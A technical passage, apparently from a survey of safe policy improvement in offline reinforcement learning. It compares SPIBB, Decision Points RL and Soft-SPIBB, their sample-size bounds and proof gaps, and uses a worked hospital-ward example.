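Two-outcome steps also allow a tighter interval. The inequality behind the earlier bounds works for any number of outcomes but is loose for two. Wienhöft and colleagues assume that, before any data, all values for the probability of a yes are equally likely. After k₁ yeses and k₂ noes, that probability follows a beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1, and a computer can find the interval that contains it with the required probability. The interval is widest when yeses and noes are equally common, so the bound uses that width for every step. This version has no closed formula for N∧, but a binary search finds it quickly.

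With 4 actions and the other settings as before, the requirements in millions of observations per pair are:

| States | SPIBB's theorem | Two outcomes per step | Two outcomes and beta interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 | 18 | 13 |
| 100 | 101 | 22 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 903 | 28 | 22 |

Wienhöft and colleagues say the two-outcome step saves a factor of 10 for around a hundred states, but their formulas give about 5 at that size and reach 10 at roughly 250 states. One step of the proof also looks incomplete, because it applies the two-outcome bound to SPIBB's long actions without explaining why this is allowed when those actions can pass through several yes/no steps and end in many different states. Engelen and colleagues still cite the beta version in 2025 as the best-known bound.

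Better intervals can't close the rest of the gap. SPIBB's theorem multiplies the model error by 4V_max/(1−γ), which is 80 on the grid, so a permitted loss of 0.1 requires an interval no wider than 0.00125. Estimating a fair coin's probability of heads that precisely, with 95% confidence, takes about 2.5 million tosses. Wienhöft and colleagues concede that the number of observations they require, over 10 million per state-action pair for 100 states, is infeasible in practice. Scholl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 about the bounds for softer variants of SPIBB. The deferral method in the next section has a different bound.

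No dataset could meet the required counts, so Wienhöft and colleagues tested the reduction indirectly in 2023. They set a threshold for standard SPIBB, computed the loss its theorem allows, and found the lower thresholds at which the new bounds allow the same loss. On the grid, a threshold of 100 would drop to about 56 with the two-outcome bound. They then ran SPIBB with each threshold 1,000 times per dataset size on three benchmarks with 25 to 376 states. On the grid, the beta version began to improve on π_b with about half the data that standard SPIBB needed.

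The saving is real, but the experiment is a weak test of the theory. A lower threshold lets SPIBB act earlier regardless of why it was lowered, and the matched loss at N∧ = 100 would be 57, far outside the grid's scale of 0 to 1. The experiment shows that these lower thresholds worked on three benchmarks, but it can't show that the bound behind them provides any protection.

### Pooling pairs that behave alike

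Engelen and colleagues keep the bound unchanged and raise the counts by pooling observations. Their method, parametric SPIBB, needs a description of the environment with a label on every transition, such as p for "the move succeeds". It groups state-action pairs whose transitions have the same complete set of labels. It then estimates the transition probabilities from each group's pooled observations and compares the pooled count with N∧.

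In this version of the grid, a move goes in the chosen direction with probability p and in each of the other three with probability (1−p)/3, and all 100 state-action pairs share the same p. A log with an average of two observations per pair therefore gives every pair a pooled count of 200. With N∧ = 200, standard SPIBB would leave π_b unchanged on such a log, while the parametric version can change the probability of any action, including those π_b never tried.

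The researchers ran each method with 1,024 random seeds. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on the grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. The researchers also removed some actions before looking at any data. If an action's best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst possible outcome, the first action can't be optimal under any transition probabilities. This pruning reduced the data needed by about a factor of 100 in a taxi task and a version of Pac-Man, but had no effect elsewhere. A more exact form of pruning was impractical because one solver needed six hours to check a single state-action pair on the grid.

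Pooling also spreads mistakes, because a wrong shared estimate is wrong for every pair in the group. In the taxi task, a resource-gathering task and rock-paper-scissors, the worst runs fell further below π_b than with standard SPIBB. Raising N∧ from 200 to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors largely suppressed these losses and preserved the saving in data. The formal guarantee was of little use at either setting because it permitted losses of about 41 at N∧ = 200 and 19 at N∧ = 1,000, while a player can only score between −20 and +20 over the 20 rounds.

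A higher threshold helps only when the labels are right. If two machine parts labelled as failing at the same rate actually fail at different rates, the pooled estimate converges to an average that may be wrong for both, however long the log is. Pooling therefore makes sense when engineering or physics gives a reason to expect a shared probability. Similar rates in the log are a poor reason to pool, since small samples often look alike by chance.

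### Choosing N∧

The counts themselves are a good starting point. For thresholds such as 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, plot the share of logged visits that fall in states with at least two well-observed actions, because Π_b-SPIBB can't change the policy anywhere else. This plot uses no outcomes, so it can't favour an action that was merely lucky. It also shows which thresholds differ at all. The four-action state has only four distinct settings:

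| N∧ | New policy | Estimated value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | always C | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 5–10 | 96% B, 4% C | 0.606 | 0.588 |
| 11–40 | 86% B, 4% C, 10% D | 0.566 | 0.548 |
| 41 or more | same as π_b | 0.52 | 0.502 |

A user with one log can't see the last column, and can't use the estimated value in its place to choose N∧. Lowering N∧ only adds policies to Π_b, so it never reduces the best value in the estimated model. Choosing the threshold with the highest estimated value therefore leads to Basic RL.

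Finding the bad runs requires repeated training runs in a simulator, on logs that π_b generates at the same size as the real log. One can then plot the mean and the 1%-CVaR of these runs against N∧, with the performance of π_b as a horizontal line, and repeat this for logs half and twice as long. Laroche and colleagues show the same information as a heatmap of N∧ against dataset size. Many runs are needed because the 1%-CVaR of 1,000 runs is the average of only the worst ten.

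If N∧ is too low, the CVaR falls below the performance of π_b, often while the mean still looks good. In a 2019 helicopter simulation with approximate counts, Laroche and colleagues found that the mean beat the baseline from N∧ = 1, but the worst 10% of runs did so only from N∧ = 8. If N∧ is too high, the mean and CVaR both match π_b, and the CVaR looks perfect only because the policy hasn't changed. A reasonable choice is the lowest threshold at which the worst runs do at least as well as π_b, provided they also do so at neighbouring thresholds and log sizes.

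The right threshold N∧ also depends on how good π_b is. Laroche and colleagues tested this on randomly generated environments with 50 states. When π_b was only slightly better than random, even Basic RL was safe, and SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When π_b was close to optimal, Π≤b-SPIBB had some slightly bad runs at low N∧, which disappeared as N∧ rose.

Many users have no simulator apart from the estimated model, which repeats the log's errors. If that model simulates a ward where C succeeds 75% of the time, a low threshold looks excellent. Simulating many environments that fit the counts is better. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, three successes in four attempts leave a probability of about one third that C's true rate is below B's logged rate of 0.60. C would therefore fall below that rate in roughly a third of the simulated wards, and the CVaR would reflect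 the harm of trusting four observations.

Tuning N∧ on outcomes from the same log weakens any guarantee, because SPIBB's theorem assumes a threshold fixed in advance. With ten candidate thresholds and δ = 0.05, the chance that the bound fails for at least one of them can be as high as 0.5. Dividing δ by ten restores the original confidence and raises the required count on the grid by only 9%. But the theorem gives no guarantee at the thresholds people actually use, so any real assurance has to come from testing the finished policy on data. If those data also helped to choose N∧, the chosen threshold may have won by luck, and its test result will tend to be too high because of the optimizer's curse, which here applies to thresholds instead of actions.

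Reusing the held-out part of the log for several choices weakens the guarantee it provides. For comparison with SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues implemented the whole-policy test of Thomas and colleagues with eleven candidates, each a mixture of the new policy and π_b, and selected the one with the highest lower confidence bound on the held-out part. Each bound can be too high with probability δ, so the chance that at least one is too high can reach 11δ. The researchers also tuned δ and found the best compromise at 0.9, which leaves only 10% confidence in each bound.

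It is safer to train on one part of the log, compare thresholds on another, and keep a third unused until N∧ is final. Splitting the log leaves fewer training observations for actions that already have few. If half the log goes to training, action B has about 20 observations instead of 40 and may fall below a threshold of 20 by chance. If the log is too small to divide, the user can still choose N∧ from the counts and an independent simulator before looking at any outcomes.

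## Deferring in states without a confident improvement

SPIBB needs to know how often π_b chooses each action, and its main version keeps using rarely tried actions at their old rate. Decision Points RL (DPRL), which Sharma and colleagues released in October 2024, does neither. In each state, its policy either always takes the same action or outputs DEFER, which leaves the decision to current practice.

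### Which actions qualify

An action qualifies in state s if it belongs to the set

A(s) = { a : n(s,a) ≥ N∧ and Q̂(s,a) ≥ V̂(s) }

A state with at least one qualifying action is a decision point. Q̂ and V̂ are estimated values under π_b. In the theory, V̂(s) is the average, over all trajectories that visit s, of the summed discounted rewards from the first visit onward. Q̂(s,a) is the same average, starting from the first time a trajectory takes action a in s. Neither requires π_b's probabilities, because the logged results already reflect the mix of actions that the decision-makers chose.

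In the four-action state, V̂ is 0.52. With N∧ = 20, actions A and B have enough observations, but A's estimate of 0.50 is below 0.52, so only B qualifies and the policy always takes it. With N∧ = 42, only A has enough observations, and its estimate is still below V̂, so the policy defers to the behaviour policy.

| N∧ | DPRL's output | True value | True value with Π_b-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | always C | 0.30 | 0.30 |
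| 5–10 | always B | 0.60 | 0.588 |
| 11–40 | always B | 0.60 | 0.548 |
| 41 or more | DEFER | 0.502 | 0.502 |

DPRL drops C and D entirely, although the log contains little data on either. This is less risky than it seems, because the test compares B with the average result of current practice, which is estimated from all 100 visits. Π≤b-SPIBB did harm at N∧ = 42 in the case where D really succeeds 60% of the time. In that case, DPRL does not change the treatment of D's patients at the same threshold. At N∧ = 20 it moves them to B, which works as well as D.

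The value test has no confidence margin of its own, so slightly harmful changes can pass it quite easily. An action with a true success rate of 0.45 would show a success rate of at least 0.52 in about 25% of logs with 20 observations of it, and in about 20% of logs with 50. B's estimated advantage of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.06, so a rule requiring 95% confidence in a positive advantage would defer here.

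The test also accepts ties. If the log contains only one action in a state, that action's estimated value equals V̂, so with enough visits the state becomes a decision point where the policy recommends what everyone already does. If every action has enough observations and each trajectory visits the state only once, the highest estimated action value can't be below the average, so the policy never defers in that state. For example, if two equally good treatments had 50 observations each, the policy would move all patients to whichever had the higher estimate. A hospital that wants a short list of worthwhile changes would have to filter out such cases itself.

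### Planning from one decision point to the next

Once the decision points are fixed, DPRL must choose among the qualifying actions at each one. To do so, it builds a reduced model that contains only the decision points and the jumps between them. The model is semi-Markov because the number of steps per jump varies.

Let ñ(s,a,s′,k) be the number of logged jumps that start with action a in decision point s and reach s′ as the next decision point after k steps. The estimates are:

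```
P̃(s′|s,a)  = Σₖ ñ(s,a,s′,k) / Σₛ″ Σₖ ñ(s,a,s″,k)
γ̃(s,a,s′) = Σₖ ñ(s,a,s′,k) γᵏ / Σₖ ñ(s,a,s′,k)
R̃(s,a)    = average discounted reward collected during
            the jumps that start with a in s
```

Suppose the ward raised the dose 20 times at one decision point. Fifteen patients next reached the four-action state, nine of them after two steps and six after five. The other five reached a different decision point after one step. The transition probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. With γ = 0.95, the discount for the first transition is (9 × 0.95² + 6 × 0.95⁵)/15 = 0.851, and for the second it is 0.95. If the two destinations are worth 0.60 and 0.40 and there is no reward on the way, raising the dose is worth 0.75 × 0.851 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.478.

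Policy iteration then runs on this smaller model, choosing in each decision point the qualifying action with the highest

R̃(s,a) + Σₛ′ P̃(s′|s,a) γ̃(s,a,s′) V(s′)

π_b makes every decision in between, as it does during the long actions in SPIBB's proof, so the logged jumps show what would happen under deferral.

The 2024 pseudocode records a jump only if another decision point follows, so a recovery after a patient's last decision point never enters R̃. Implementers can fix this by treating the end of a trajectory as one more decision point, with value zero. The pseudocode also counts the reward at the arrival step twice, once in the jump that ends there and once in the jump that starts there.

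The qualifying test can exclude an action that would be better under the updated policy. This happens in the earlier choice between a transfer to the four-action state and an operation with a success rate of 0.54, if both are well observed and current practice uses them equally often. Ignoring discounting, the transfer's value estimated from the log is 0.52 and V̂ is 0.53. The transfer therefore fails the test by 0.01, and DPRL always operates, earning 0.54. But DPRL has also changed the four-action state to "always B", which makes the transfer worth 0.60. Π_b-SPIBB re-evaluates both options after each update, so it picks the transfer and earns 0.548.

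If we add a third option, waiting, which succeeds 40% of the time, and current practice uses each option a third of the time, V̂ drops to 0.487, so both the transfer and the operation qualify. The planner then chooses the transfer because it leads to a state worth 0.60. DPRL thus has more actions to choose from when current practice is worse.

### Why deferred states cost nothing

The safety argument rests on the performance-difference identity. Write V_b, Q_b and A_b for the true values and advantages under π_b. Suppose the new policy π makes the decisions, and at each step t add the discounted quantity γV_b(s_{t+1}) − V_b(s_t) to the reward. Each state's value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so over the whole trajectory everything cancels except −V_b at the start state, which is −ρ(π_b). Therefore

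ρ(π) − ρ(π_b) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r_t + γV_b(s_{t+1}) − V_b(s_t) ) ]

Given the state and action at step t, the first two terms in the inner brackets average to Q_b(s_t,a_t), so the whole bracket averages to the advantage:

ρ(π) − ρ(π_b) = E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ A_b(s_t,a_t) ]

In a deferred state, π_b chooses the action. The average advantage there is Σₐ π_b(a|s) Q_b(s,a) − V_b(s), which is zero by the definition of V_b. Individual actions may be much better or worse than average, but their advantages cancel when weighted by π_b. This result holds only if the clinicians act in deferred states as they did in the log.

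Only decision points can therefore cause a loss. If every qualifying action has a true advantage of at least −ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1−γ), because the weights γᵗ sum to 1/(1−γ). This bound holds whichever qualifying actions the policy takes, so a mistake in the semi-Markov model can reduce the improvement but can't invalidate the bound.

To find ε, Sharma and colleagues use McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity strays from its average when it depends on many independent inputs that each have little influence. Here the inputs are the logged returns. For one state-action pair, the chance that the estimated advantage is too high by ε or more is at most exp(−ε²N∧/V_max²). Let C(N∧) be the number of pairs with at least N∧ observations. Adding up the chances for all these pairs and setting the total to δ gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

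ρ(π_DP) − ρ(π_b) ≥ − V_max/(1−γ) · √( (1/N∧) · log( C(N∧)/δ ) )

The size of the state space does not appear directly in DPRL's bound, which has no 2^|S| term like the one in SPIBB's. SPIBB's proof has to bound the error in an estimated next-state distribution for each state-action pair, while DPRL's only has to bound the error in an average return.

The five-by-five grid has 100 state-action pairs. If all of them are well observed, with γ = 0.95, V_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, the two theorems permit these losses:

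| N∧ | DPRL | SPIBB, before subtracting the estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.3 | 128 |
| 50 | 7.8 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 18 |
| 20,000 | 0.39 | 4.0 |
| 300,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

DPRL's bound is about ten times tighter, so DPRL needs about a hundredth of the observations for the same guarantee. But with N∧ = 50 the bound still allows a loss of 7.8 where no policy can have a return above 1, so it guarantees nothing. In the four-action state, with no later decisions and N∧ = 20, the bound allows a loss of 0.43, while the behaviour policy's value is only 0.502.

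Part of this looseness is avoidable. The theorem assumes that the policy is at a decision point at every step. If decision points make up only 5% of the discounted time under the new policy, the permitted loss at N∧ = 50 falls from 7.8 to 0.39. However, we can measure this share from the log only for π_b, and the new policy may steer patients toward decision points or away from them. The proof also discards the estimated advantage, although an action with an estimated advantage of 0.08 has a true advantage of at least 0.08 − ε. Keeping this term would lower the permitted loss when the estimated advantage is large, as the estimated gain does in SPIBB's theorem.

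### A gap in the proof

The proof adds up error probabilities over the pairs with at least N∧ observations. This is valid if the list of pairs is fixed in advance, but here the log determines the list, which can therefore be correlated with the results. Suppose raising the dose sends some patients to intensive care. A treatment used only there reaches N∧ observations when many patients end up there, which is also when raising the dose looks worst. Given the list, the returns are no longer an ordinary random sample, so the error probability for each pair may be higher than the proof assumes.

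A more careful argument can cover every state-action pair and every possible count, and bound the errors in Q̂ and V̂ separately. For 100 pairs and 1,000 trajectories, this raises the permitted loss at N∧ = 50 from 7.8 to about 15.6. For a million pairs, it would be about 19.8. Contrary to the theorem, the bound then depends on the size of the state space, but only logarithmically, so most of the gain over SPIBB's bound remains.

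The written proof also has smaller mistakes. Two inequalities point the wrong way, and the last line has 2N∧ where the theorem has N∧. Using 2N∧ would reduce 7.8 to 5.5, but the preceding step supports only 7.8.

### Continuous states

Most safe policy improvement methods with a guarantee rely on discrete environments, as Engelen and colleagues note. When states consist of measurements such as blood pressure, hardly any state occurs twice, so exact counts are useless. DPRL's continuous version instead counts neighbours, which are the logged states within a distance r of the current state s. V̂(s) is the average return from these neighbours. Q̂(s,a) is the average return from the neighbours where the decision-maker took action a, and n(s,a) is the number of such neighbours. The qualifying test stays the same. If several actions pass, the policy takes the one with the highest Q̂(s,a), and if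 none passes, it defers.

The program stores the whole log in a search tree and computes an answer for a state only when queried, so there is no training in the usual sense. A small radius keeps the neighbours similar to the current patient but leaves few of them, so the policy often defers. A large radius produces more decision points, but they are based on patients who may have little in common with the current one.

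The theorem for this version replaces C(N∧) with M(r,N∧), the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the well-observed region. It also subtracts a penalty of 3ε_r, where ε_r is the largest difference in true action value within one ball. Sharma and colleagues suggest estimating M(r,N∧) with a clustering algorithm, but ε_r cannot be determined from the log. The penalty looks too small, because the proof bounds the advantage at each step and the performance-difference identity multiplies such errors by 1/(1−γ). The penalty should therefore be 3ε_r/(1−γ), which is 60ε_r at γ = 0.95. If the chance of recovery varies by 0.02 within a ball, the penalty is 1.2, more than the range of outcomes in our examples.

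### One improvement step or several

The continuous version has no semi-Markov model and plans only one step beyond current practice. It estimates what would happen if the policy took one different action now and π_b made every later decision. In the ward with three options, it picks the operation at 0.54 over the transfer at 0.52, because the estimate for the transfer doesn't include the improvement the policy would also make to the next decision. Sharma and colleagues list this as a limitation and plan a version that looks further ahead.

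A single step of improvement has advantages when data are limited. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared one step of improvement on the behaviour policy's values with methods that alternate repeatedly between evaluation and improvement. The comparison used D4RL, a standard collection of logged data from simulated robots, where a score of 100 is roughly expert level. On medium-quality data for a hopping robot, one step scored 83, several full steps 53, and continuous updating 54, all with the same penalty for leaving the behaviour policy. On data from random actions for a running robot, one step scored lowest, at 7, compared with 14 for several full steps and 16 for continuous updating.

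Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons why repeated improvement fails. After the first step, the learner has to evaluate a policy that did not produce the log, and less and less of the data is relevant to that policy. Each further step also repeats the optimizer's curse and spreads its errors to other states. They recommend several steps when the log is large and covers many actions, and a single step when the behaviour policy is fairly good but the log covers few alternatives. Most hospital records probably fit the second case.

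The two approaches are less distinct than these results suggest. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023) studied methods that take many steps but lower the estimated values of actions missing from the log, in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that, at one particular penalty strength and under fairly restrictive assumptions, such a method returns the same policy as a one-step method. Heavy caution at every step can thus undo the benefit of taking more steps. They also warn that a single step fails to find the optimal policy on most tasks.

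In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) asked whether several small steps work better than one large one. Each step in their method balances a higher estimated value against the distance from a reference policy, and each new policy becomes the reference for the next step. A small example shows why the number of steps can matter. Start at the point (1, 1) and minimise ½(x² + 2y²), with a penalty for moving. One step of size h ends at (1/(1+h), 1/(1+2h)), while two steps of size 1 end at (1/4, 1/9). A single step reaches x = 1/4 only with h = 3, which gives y = 1/7, so no single step ends at the same point as the two steps.

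Their experiments used nine D4RL tasks and a range of total step sizes. With small totals, four steps and one step did about equally well, averaging 69 and 67. With medium totals, four steps averaged 80 and one step 42, and with large totals they averaged 41 and 19. Taking several steps seems mainly to make the method less sensitive to a total that is too large. When Choi and colleagues chose the total on two simulated robots and tested it on a third, the gap was smaller, with four steps scoring 78 and one step 75, and four steps did worse on one of the three robots.

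It is also unclear why the smaller steps helped. In a control experiment, each later policy used the first policy as its reference instead of the policy just before it. This made almost no difference on average, but the effect of updating the reference ranged from a gain of 25 points on one task to a loss of 33 on another.

This evidence applies to DPRL only indirectly. In the 2026 study, "one step" means one policy update against value estimates that keep changing during training. DPRL's continuous version averages the logged returns of π_b and never revises them. A second step would need the returns of the improved policy, which the log does not contain, and the safety proof would no longer apply. A ward can instead deploy the first change and collect a new log. Once B is standard in the four-action state, the transfer's estimated value in the new records will be about 0.60, and it will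 then qualify as an improvement over the operation.

### Tests in simulation

In 2024, Sharma and colleagues compared DPRL with SPIBB, PQI and conservative Q-learning (CQL). PQI is a pessimistic method that lowers the value of state-action pairs that are rare in the log. CQL lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the log, using a penalty weight α that the user sets.

The "forest" problem is one of two small problems that show where these methods can go wrong. Its first decision has three actions. One leads into a forest of many good states, another leads into a forest of bad ones, and the behaviour policy mostly takes the third, which is safe but mediocre. Suppose the log contains 40 trips into the good forest, spread over 20 paths with two visits each. PQI assigns low values to all these paths because each has so few visits, and it avoids the forest. But the 40 trips together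 are good evidence about the decision to enter, and DPRL uses them because it averages the returns of whole trajectories. PQI's 5%-CVaR stayed low even with fairly large datasets. Lowering PQI's threshold is unsafe because it may then accept the bad forest.

In the other problem, one of ten actions is the best, another is mediocre but common in the log, and the other eight are very bad in ways that are hard to detect. CQL stays with the common action when α is high and tries the bad ones when α is low. Neither CQL nor SPIBB consistently learned safe policies. In SPIBB's case this may be partly because it has to keep the behaviour policy's probability for every rare action, including the bad ones. The researchers designed both problems to expose these weaknesses, so the results show that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

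In the ten-by-ten gridworld, a somewhat broader test, a "careless expert" moves optimally except in a few cells, where it takes the worst action 90% of the time. The researchers generated 500 datasets of 10 to 500 trajectories. A threshold of N∧ = 20 worked well for all the count-based methods. DPRL had a better 5%-CVaR than the alternatives and about the same mean. Raising N∧ made DPRL safer but lowered its mean, because fewer states still allowed the optimal action. In states where several actions qualified, a higher N∧ also led DPRL to choose the better one more often. SPIBB did worse when it had to estimate the expert's probabilities from the log.

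DPRL is well suited to correcting a careless expert, whose mistakes are frequent, severe and confined to a few states, but it needs a lot of data to do so. If the remaining 10% of decisions in a careless cell go to the best action, collecting 20 observations of that action takes about 200 visits. With 100 trajectories that each pass through the cell once, DPRL would usually defer there. Some of its good CVaR on small datasets probably comes from changing the behaviour policy very little.

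For continuous states, the researchers used five Atari games with 100,000 logged samples each and evaluated every trained policy on 20 episodes. DPRL learned good policies in all five games, and the other methods were less consistent. It is unclear how bad the logged behaviour was. The main text describes an expert who takes the worst action half the time, but the appendix describes an even mix of a fully trained player and one at an earlier stage of training, which would be a much milder test.

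The competing methods were also not at their strongest. CQL ran on a network with a single hidden layer of 16 units, and SPIBB had to estimate the behaviour policy. DPRL performed best with N∧ = 5 in every game, the lowest value tried, where the safety theorem gives no meaningful guarantee. The Atari results therefore support DPRL as a practical method for noisy logs but provide little evidence about its guarantee. The researchers also tested it on hospital records of patients with low blood pressure, where it deferred more than 95% of the time.

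### Later work

The version Sharma and colleagues published at a statistics conference in May 2025 keeps the method and main claims. Its abstract gives more emphasis to the idea behind the forest problem, that sparsely visited states still contribute to value estimates through whole trajectories.

Later papers have cited DPRL without testing it. *Bellman-Certified Rounding for Sparse Policy Deployment in MDPs* (Peng, 2026) mentions it as work on reliable decision points and studies a problem that DPRL's users will also face. An organisation may be able to change its practice in only k states, and the best k are hard to identify because a change in one state affects how often patients reach the others. In Peng's tests, picking changes greedily lost only about 0.18% of the achievable return on average. A rounding method lost about as much but needed a median of 6 policy evaluations instead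 of 26. These results assume a known model of the environment, which a ward ranking DPRL's suggestions by estimated advantage does not have. The ward's highest-ranked suggestions are also the most likely to be ranked too high by chance.

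## Limiting change in proportion to uncertainty

Soft-SPIBB, which Nadjahi and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces SPIBB's all-or-nothing threshold with a budget. The policy may change the probability of any action, but changes to poorly observed actions use up the budget faster.

### A budget in each state

Let e(s,a) be the uncertainty of a state-action pair, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n(s,a). In every state, the new policy must satisfy

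Σₐ e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

where ε is the budget. Moving probability from one action to another incurs a charge for both, because one probability falls and the other rises. Π_b-SPIBB is a special case, with e infinite for pairs in the bootstrapped set and ε/2 for all others. The absolute changes in a state can't add up to more than 2, so the well-observed actions are then free to change completely.

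Popular online methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) also keep each new policy close to an earlier reference policy, but they limit changes regardless of how much data supports them. Nadjahi and colleagues argue that on a fixed log, such a limit is too cautious if the reference is always π_b. If the reference moves with each update, the policy ends up at the Basic RL solution.

Soft-SPIBB alternates between evaluation and improvement in the estimated model, as SPIBB does. The exact version solves a linear programme in each state to find the policy with the highest estimated value within the budget. The approximate version takes probability from the worst-looking actions first:

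```
budget ← ε
for each action a⁻, from the lowest Q̂ upward:
    stop if a⁻ has the highest Q̂ or the budget is spent
    a⁺ ← the action with the highest (Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,a⁻)) / e(s,a)
    move probability from a⁻ to a⁺ as far as the budget allows
    budget ← budget − (amount moved) × (e(s,a⁻) + e(s,a⁺))
```

Repeated approximate updates can cycle between policies, so the algorithm accepts an update only if it raises the estimated value. In the 2019 timing test, the approximate version ran faster than Π_b-SPIBB.

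### What a budget of 0.1 allows

In the four-action state, an uncertainty of 1/√n is 0.147 for A, 0.158 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.316 for D. With ε = 0.1, the exact solution moves all of D's 10% to C, which uses 0.082 of the budget. The rest allows another 2.8 percentage points to move from A to C. C's share rises from 4% to about 17%, although the log contains only four observations of it. The policy's estimated value is 0.582, but its true value is 0.506, barely above the behaviour policy's 0.502.

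SPIBB with N∧ = 20 would have kept C at 4%. Soft-SPIBB allows C to change but limits the risk. If every estimate is within its uncertainty of the truth, as it is here, the estimated gain can't be wrong by more than ε. The estimated gain is 0.062, so any true loss is at most 0.038.

The approximate algorithm does better in this state because it divides each gain by the uncertainty of the receiving action. For D's patients, B scores 0.40/0.158 = 2.5 and C only 0.55/0.5 = 1.1. B therefore receives all of D's share and about 17 percentage points of A's, which gives a true value of 0.559. The exact algorithm looks for the highest estimated value that fits the budget, and that leads it to the lucky estimate:

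| ε | C's share, exact | Estimated value, exact | True value, exact | True value, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 17% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 32% | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The difference was similar but smaller in the 2019 experiments on random environments, where the exact version did slightly better on average but slightly worse in its worst runs. Scholl and colleagues left the exact version out of their 2022 tests because of numerical problems.

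### The gap in the safety proof

Nadjahi and colleagues proved two safety theorems. One covers policies that respect the budget and, in every state, choose actions whose expected value is at least that of π_b's actions, according to the estimated action values under π_b. With probability at least 1 − δ, such a policy performs at most εV_max/(1−γ) worse than π_b. The proof uses the performance-difference identity from the previous section and bounds the error at each step by εV_max.

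For this theorem, the uncertainty is

e(s,a) = √( (2/n(s,a)) · log( 2|S||A|/δ ) )

With one state, four actions and δ = 0.05, this is about 3.2 times the 1/√n used in the example. The example's budget of 0.1 therefore corresponds to ε = 0.32, so the theorem would permit a loss of up to 0.32 at 95% confidence.

Soft-SPIBB can fail the extra test when it runs for more than one round. For example, the transfer to the four-action state looks better than the operation only after the policy in that state has improved. The algorithm then moves patients to the transfer, although its value under π_b is below average. Stopping after one round would satisfy the test, but in the 2019 experiments this did not make the policies safer and limited performance on large datasets.

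The other theorem was meant to cover the full algorithm. It assumes that uncertainty grows slowly along a trajectory. The average uncertainty of the next state-action pair must be at most κ times that of the current one, where κ is less than 1/γ. At γ = 0.95, uncertainty can grow by up to about 5% per step.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022) that this assumption fails in very simple environments. Suppose the ward raised the dose 20 times and the patients then split evenly among four states that no other decision leads to. The log has 20 observations of the decision but only five of each resulting state. Since uncertainty is proportional to 1/√n, it doubles in one step. With k equally likely outcomes, it grows by at least a factor of √k, so two outcomes are enough to break the assumption at any discount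 factor γ above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random environments from the 2019 experiments. When γ was above 0.6, they found no behaviour policy and dataset for which the assumption held everywhere.

By then, two other works had repeated the claim that Soft-SPIBB is provably safe. The counterexample removes the guarantee but does not show that the algorithm returns bad policies. Soft-SPIBB still did well in the 2022 experiments.

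Scholl and colleagues also corrected the theorem that includes the extra test. The original proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a bound for averages of independent quantities, to action values computed from the estimated model, which are not such averages. The corrected theorem uses averages of logged returns instead, as DPRL does, but still requires those returns to be independent.

### Two corrected algorithms

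Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB keeps the original budget and adds the missing test as a constraint. It tracks a second quantity to ensure that, as estimated from the logged returns, the new policy's mix of actions in each state is no worse than π_b's. The corrected theorem then applies, with a permitted loss of εG_max/(1−γ), where G_max is the largest possible absolute return.

The added constraint can block good changes. If current practice splits patients evenly between the operation and the transfer, the algorithm can't raise the transfer's share above 50%, however much the later state improves. DPRL excluded the transfer for much the same reason.

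Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB counts only increases in probability toward the limit ε, so dropping a rare action does not count. It relates to Soft-SPIBB as Π≤b-SPIBB does to Π_b-SPIBB and, like Π≤b-SPIBB, has no safety theorem. Each shift in probability now counts once instead of twice, and the researchers chose half the limit after tuning. With ε = 0.05 in the four-action state, B's probability rises to 72% and C's stays at 4%, for a true value of 0.564. In 2022 this heuristic performed best in the SPIBB family on both benchmarks, ahead of the version with a guarantee.

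Even the version with a theorem had no meaningful guarantee at its tuned settings. Scholl and colleagues used ε = 2 and δ = 1 on the random environments, where returns lie between 0 and 1. At these values, the theorem bounds the loss at 40 with a confidence of zero.

### How much data the corrected bound needs

Scholl and colleagues also ran the corrected algorithm with settings that make the bound informative. They used Wet Chicken, a simulation with 25 states and five actions in which a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall but returns to the start if it goes over. The behaviour policy earns 29.5 and the best possible policy 43.1. With ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees 21.5, which is 8 less than the behaviour policy earns. Even this guarantee is weak, because choosing actions uniformly at random earns 20.7.

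The small budget allows little change. At δ = 0.01, the policy can shift only about 11 percentage points of probability between two actions with 10,000 observations each. Switching completely from one to the other would take about 810,000 observations of each.

The researchers tried a second uncertainty formula, based on a bound by Maurer and Pontil, that takes the variance of the returns into account. If an action's returns vary little, fewer observations are enough to estimate their average. The formula is looser than Hoeffding's when there are few observations, but it helped on long logs. The table gives the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs:

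| Logged steps | Hoeffding | Variance-based |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 |

The bound held in every run, which suggests it is too loose. Scholl and colleagues excluded Π_b-SPIBB from this test because it would need a threshold of about 2 million for the same permitted loss at δ = 0.05, though they print 1.83 million, which matches δ = 0.95. A budget at least allows small changes before the log is large enough for a complete switch.

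### Limiting the ratio to the old probability

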